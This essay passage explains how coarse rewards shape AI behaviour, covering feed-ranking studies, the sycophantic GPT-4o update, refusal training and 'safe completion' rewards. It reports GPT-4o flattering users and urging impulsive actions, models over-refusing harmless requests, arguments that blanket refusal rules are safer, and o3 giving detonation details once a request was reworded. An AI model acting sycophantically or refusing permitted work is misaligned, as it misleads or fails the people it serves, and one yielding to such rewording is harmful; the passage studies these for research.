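| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking therefore did slightly better than the plain list overall, but users said they wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones it left out. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so they spent more time with a feed that showed them political tweets they said they wanted less.

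Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A user's report of wanting to see a tweet can also be a coarse label, since it merges fair posts with flattering attacks on the user's opponents. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed tilting further towards the user's side.

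The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so it does not show whether the ranking changes anyone's attitudes for long. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Comparing the ranked feed with the plain list may understate the effect of ranking, because the ranked feed influences whom people follow and what others write, and so what appears in the plain list.

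A newer study suggests why the ranking doesn't match users' preferences. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users in autumn 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They then used a language model to label the values in those users' feeds. A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's order of values matched the feed's exactly. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values the ranking promoted among those posts. The latter was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a replication it was slightly positive for Republicans.

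The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but the posts they replied to showed almost no correlation (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply in order to argue, yet code that Twitter released in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and are then shown more of them. They have not tested this causally, and their data on users' own engagement covers only 961 actions by 149 people, with replies making up 6.8% of engagement.

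### Changing the feed for six months

Facebook's leaders worried that a less divisive feed would reduce engagement. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension altered the feeds of the 9,386 participants, except for a control group that kept the platforms' usual ranking. Some alternatives promoted posts that might appeal across party lines, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. Another added news from reliable outlets.

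Across all five rankings combined, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the drop offset about two and a half years of growth. The effect on the full index of polarisation was small, about 0.03 standard deviations. Two of the rankings, the one that also demoted toxic posts and the one that added news, each had a significant effect on their own.

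Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. A less polarising feed therefore does not always reduce engagement. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

Other field experiments found mixed effects on polarisation. In one by Piccardi and colleagues, cited by Stray and colleagues, demoting hostile posts on X for ten days narrowed the gap by 2.1 degrees. Gauthier and colleagues moved X users between the ranked and chronological feeds and found no change in polarisation. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram that restored a chronological feed or limited reshares also found no change. Removing the engagement ranking may do less than adding a score for the quality the designer wants, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

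Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only in desktop browsers and only for a small share of each platform's users. Publishers and politicians had no reason to change what they wrote, so the experiment could not measure the kind of adaptation the Polish party described.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI clearly recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning users to the previous version on Monday.

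OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and fresher data.

Suppose someone asks whether to quit a job to sell an untested product. A frank answer about the risks might earn a thumbs-up because it helped, and an enthusiastic answer might earn the same thumbs-up because it was pleasant to read. A thumbs-down can mean that the answer was wrong or that it was unwelcome. Users usually click before they know how the advice will turn out, so the rating usually can't reflect the outcome. OpenAI acknowledged in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions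 with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Invented numbers can show how both could be true. Suppose the combined reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and three separate changes each reduce this lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.18, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the original reward multiplies the odds of the frank answer over the flattering one by about 20. Any single change lowers that factor to about 6, which still favours the frank answer, while all three lower it to 0.55.

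It is uncertain how much of the shift came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figure. It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the change. It also wrote that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. The explanation does not compare the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal, which would isolate the signal's effect.

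The two accounts also leave unclear how OpenAI had used thumbs ratings before. The first describes them as an existing part of how it teaches its models, while the second describes them as an additional reward signal introduced in this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs ratings. He considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

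### Checks that shared the same blind spot

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with reactions to the existing model. But the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so a pleasing answer could do well for the same reason it did well in training. The trial could show that the update had raised the proxy, but not that the answers had helped anyone.

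The only warning came from some expert testers, who judged the model's behaviour as a whole and felt that it was "slightly" off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and its favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI then promised to make sycophancy tests part of its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early and comment on them. It said it would revise how it collects feedback, weight long-term satisfaction heavily and give users more control over the model's personality.

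### What a new weight can repair

Facebook had recorded which reaction each user clicked. The reward merged anger with love only because the company gave them the same weight. Its researchers could therefore study the two separately in existing data, and the company could separate them in the reward by changing a weight. The pooled preferences in the previous section, by contrast, included no record of why each rater had chosen an answer.

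OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings also didn't distinguish helping users from pleasing them, so halving the weight of a thumbs-up halves the reward for both. This can let other signals control the model's behavior again, as the primary signal apparently did before April, but it also halves the influence of any useful information in the ratings. To reward help without rewarding flattery, the company needs another measurement, such as a sycophancy test or a follow-up question about whether the advice worked.

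Facebook's angry reaction had the same limit, because it did not record whether a user was angry at the post or at the injustice it described. Setting its weight to zero stopped angry reactions from promoting hostile posts, but also from promoting news reports that made readers rightly angry about a local scandal.

OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could separate some cases that a thumbs-up merges. For example, someone who quits a job on bad advice may be unhappy with ChatGPT six months later, though a user who simply enjoys daily praise may still be satisfied.

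## Refusal training: scoring the request or scoring the answer

Thumbs ratings did not record whether an answer had helped the user or only pleased them. Safety training has often used a reward that records whether a model refused a request but not what its answer contained.

Developers want chatbots to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime. In the simplest form of refusal training, a person or a classifier labels each training request as allowed or forbidden. A grader then labels the reply as complying or refusing, and the reward depends on the two labels.

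| Request | Reply complies | Reply refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 1 | 0 |
| Forbidden | 0 | 1 |

The categories "complying" and "refusing" each merge replies that the designer values differently. If someone asks about a dangerous chemical reaction, a general account of the danger and a complete working procedure both count as complying. "I can't help with that" counts as refusing, and so does a reply that declines, explains the risk and suggests a safer alternative.

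The model receives the request but not its label. Suppose a share p of similar training requests were forbidden. Refusing then earns p on average and complying earns 1 − p, so refusing earns more when p is above one half. The model therefore learns to refuse harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, which researchers call over-refusal. An ambiguous request that looks mostly harmless gets a full answer, including any details that would help someone with bad intentions.

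If a cautious partial answer earned 0.7 however the request was labeled, it would be the best choice whenever p, the probability that the request is forbidden, was between 0.3 and 0.7. When replies are labeled only as complying or refusing, a partial answer never earns more than the better of those two choices. A heavier penalty for complying with forbidden requests only moves the threshold for refusing. If the penalty were 3 points, the model would refuse whenever p was above 0.2, so it would comply with fewer forbidden requests but refuse more harmless ones.

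In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, for the technical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused outright when they worded it more bluntly, although both versions asked for the same information.

### Refusing harmless requests

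"How to kill a python process" contains a violent word but only asks how to stop a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this example to explain over-refusal, and notes that training a model to reject more harmful prompts can also make it reject more harmless ones like this.

Tests on ordinary questions can miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. One such model refused 12.2% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. With a defence against jailbreaks added, it refused 28.3% of them but fewer than 1% of ordinary questions in science, mathematics and programming.

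Some commercial models over-refuse much less. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on topics covered by its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. It also reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest rates of any recent model. But the trade-off still appears in some areas, such as programming related to cybersecurity, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

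Rates from different tests are hard to compare. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, warns that results depend heavily on the prompts, the judge and the setting. It used two judges from different model families because a judge's safety training can bias its verdicts, especially on borderline answers.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI took a step towards scoring what a reply contains in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). In their method, the class of the request still determines the type of reply. The model should comply with some requests, give others a brief "hard" refusal, and give someone who is thinking of self-harm a "soft" refusal that acknowledges their feelings.

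Within each type, a language model estimates the probability φ_i that a simple statement about the reply is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". The total reward is

R = R_help + Σ w_i φ_i,

where R_help comes from a reward model trained on helpfulness. The researchers fit the weights w_i so that better replies outrank worse ones. This separates a polite refusal from a judgemental one, but a forbidden request still calls for a refusal, even if the model could safely answer part of it.

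Mu and colleagues compared the rules with ratings from people. Their first model trained on human safety ratings refused every harmless request in the test set, and so earned a perfect safety score. Too few of the rated examples included a low-ranked refusal of a harmless request, so the reward model scored such refusals almost as high as helpful answers, although the safety ratings made up only 1% of its data. The researchers added more low-ranked refusals and trained again.

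The table shows how the corrected model compared with the others when members of the research team judged the replies.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings, corrected | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training on the rules nearly eliminated the extra refusals but led to some unsafe answers that training on human ratings had prevented. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic grader found no disallowed content in 96.0% of replies from the rule-trained model, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human ratings. Changing the mix of training requests also reduced one type of error while increasing the other, as the threshold calculation predicts.

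### Moving the reward onto the answer

A reply can avoid harm and still be useless. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), more than 30% of a model's replies to safety-related prompts received the lowest of five helpfulness scores.

OpenAI's answer, which it first used in GPT-5, was to reward "safe completions". OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the method as a further step after the rule-based rewards developed for GPT-4. Yuan and colleagues give each reply a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

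r = h · s.

The safety score is 1 if the reply follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it breaks the policy severely or clearly, and in between for minor or borderline violations. A reply can earn its helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

Here are some invented scores for replies to an ambiguous request.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
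|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |

All four replies now earn different rewards. If the designer added the scores instead, the dangerous instructions would earn 1.0 and the curt refusal 1.1, because helpfulness would make up for almost all of the missing safety.

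Multiplication has a weakness too, because a safe but useless refusal earns hardly more than a dangerous answer. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the curt refusal over the dangerous instructions by only 2.7, compared with about 400 for the general explanation. The method therefore depends on the model's ability to find a safe reply that is also useful, which may be why Yuan and colleagues found that it worked especially well for stronger models.

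The product also gives some different replies the same reward. A fully safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5 ties with a fully helpful one whose safety score is 0.5. More generally, extra detail increases the reward whenever it raises helpfulness by a larger factor than it lowers safety. An answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 receives 0.63, slightly more than the general explanation, despite a minor policy violation.

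Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI trains the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity, which had been based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy is based on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a usable guide.

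The request still matters under the new policy. If a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to provide even general information that it would give other users.

GPT-5 declined to give the specific figures when given the engineering version of the pyrotechnics request. It then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' manuals, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

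### How the new reward compared with refusal training

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, although those models differ in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT conversations on sensitive topics, with four replies to each. Another model classified the user's intent and graded the replies.

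The table shows how results changed with the new method. Helpfulness is scored from 1 to 4, and only for replies the grader judged safe.

| User's apparent intent | Safety, matched models | Helpfulness, matched models | Safety, GPT-5 compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Ambiguous | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

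The coarse-reward explanation predicts the safety gain on ambiguous requests, since those are the requests where a partial answer can be better than full compliance or refusal. GPT-5 was also more helpful than o3 for all three kinds of intent.

The large helpfulness gain on malicious requests should be interpreted more cautiously. Graders gave a plain refusal 1, safety education 2 and a useful alternative 3, so a model that correctly refused in one sentence could not score well. The new reward trained the model to produce the kind of reply that scored higher on this scale. The matched model also became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

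They therefore measured how harmful the remaining unsafe replies were, using a grader that did not see OpenAI's policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. This share can fall simply because a model makes more minor mistakes. But in the main test, the balance also shifted from serious to minor harm when the researchers counted all replies, not only the unsafe ones. In the matched comparison on biological risks, safety stayed about the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

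Human reviewers reached similar conclusions. Three to five of them compared the replies to each of 2,000 prompts, judging safety for themselves because they did not see OpenAI's policy. For the matched models, they rated 90% of the new method's replies safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the new method's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%, with the rest tied. The new method reduced the share of replies they considered clearly unsafe by a third, and that share fell by half from o3 to GPT-5.

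### Later models and other developers

By September 2026 OpenAI had made safe completion a standard measure. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main score on difficult conversations, and applies the same idea to actions a model takes with software tools. The rate is the share of replies and actions the policy allows, so a curt refusal counts the same as a useful safe answer. OpenAI therefore measures over-refusal separately. It reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, gave more help with legitimate ones, and was less likely to add excessive or judgemental warnings.

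These comparisons are between whole models, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from rewarding the content of the answer. OpenAI also kept firm refusals for some requests. When it tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Astra is more restrictive with users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk and with those thought to be under 18. The Next Web (2026) reports that it refuses to write programs that demonstrate how to exploit a security flaw, although defenders use such programs as well as attackers. OpenAI plans to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate requests. Information about the user can distinguish between people who send identical requests, which a score for the answer alone cannot do.

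Anthropic had already moved in a similar direction. Yuan and colleagues note that its February 2025 account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes training the model to prefer replies that follow the policy and are more helpful, although it does not multiply separate scores. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method changes what a refusal contains but not which requests the model refuses.

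Other researchers still make the reward depend on the class of the request. In *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a model earns a high safety score for refusing malicious requests, while a judge scores its helpfulness on harmless ones. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) awards 1.5 points for any safe reply to a harmful request. For a sensitive request, a safe reply earns 0.5 points and complying adds 1.0. This reward encourages the model to answer sensitive questions, but when a request is harmful, a curt refusal and a useful redirection earn the same safety score.

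### The case for a coarse rule

A rule such as "refuse every request to write attack software" is easy to audit, because an inspector checks only what the user asked for and whether the model refused. Users can also learn what to expect. Judging whether an answer makes harm materially easier is harder, because it requires subject knowledge and careful inspectors may disagree.

Mu and colleagues found that language models also graded more accurately when they judged one specific point, such as whether a reply contained an apology, than when they applied a whole policy. But accuracy on these specific points still ranged from 44% for their smallest grader to 94% for their largest.

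A content grader can also misapply the policy. OpenAI traced one poor safety score for GPT-5.5 to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. The evaluation counted these translations as violations, though the policy allowed them.

Mistakes in the other direction are more dangerous when the grader's score is used as a reward. Suppose the grader always misses one kind of hazardous detail, and including it raises an answer's helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.9. The answers with and without the detail both get a safety score of 1, so at β = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of the hazardous answer over the safer one by about 20. Under refusal training, the hazardous answer to a forbidden request gets no reward as long as the grader can tell an answer from a refusal.

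However, the coarse rule is only as reliable as its classification of requests. In the rule-based rewards work, human labellers agreed with only 85% of the automatic decisions that a request should receive a full answer. Refusal training can also be unpredictable near the boundary. In the pyrotechnics example, a small change in wording switched o3 between answering fully and refusing.

When the possible harm is severe, a developer may accept many unnecessary refusals. Anthropic does this with classifiers that run alongside Claude Fable 5 and are separate from the reward that trained it. They pass some requests about subjects such as cybersecurity to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that it had set the classifiers conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

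How much this hinders users depends heavily on the subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed over about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2026. Its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards could get in the way of legitimate users, and let people retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

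Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but has stronger safeguards. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, using Anthropic's published results, that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks that did not involve cybersecurity. Anthropic said the classifiers would still block some harmless or borderline uses as a precaution, though they produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch.

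A developer can also narrow a coarse rule without grading every answer in detail. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026. The company still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve research or cause serious harm.
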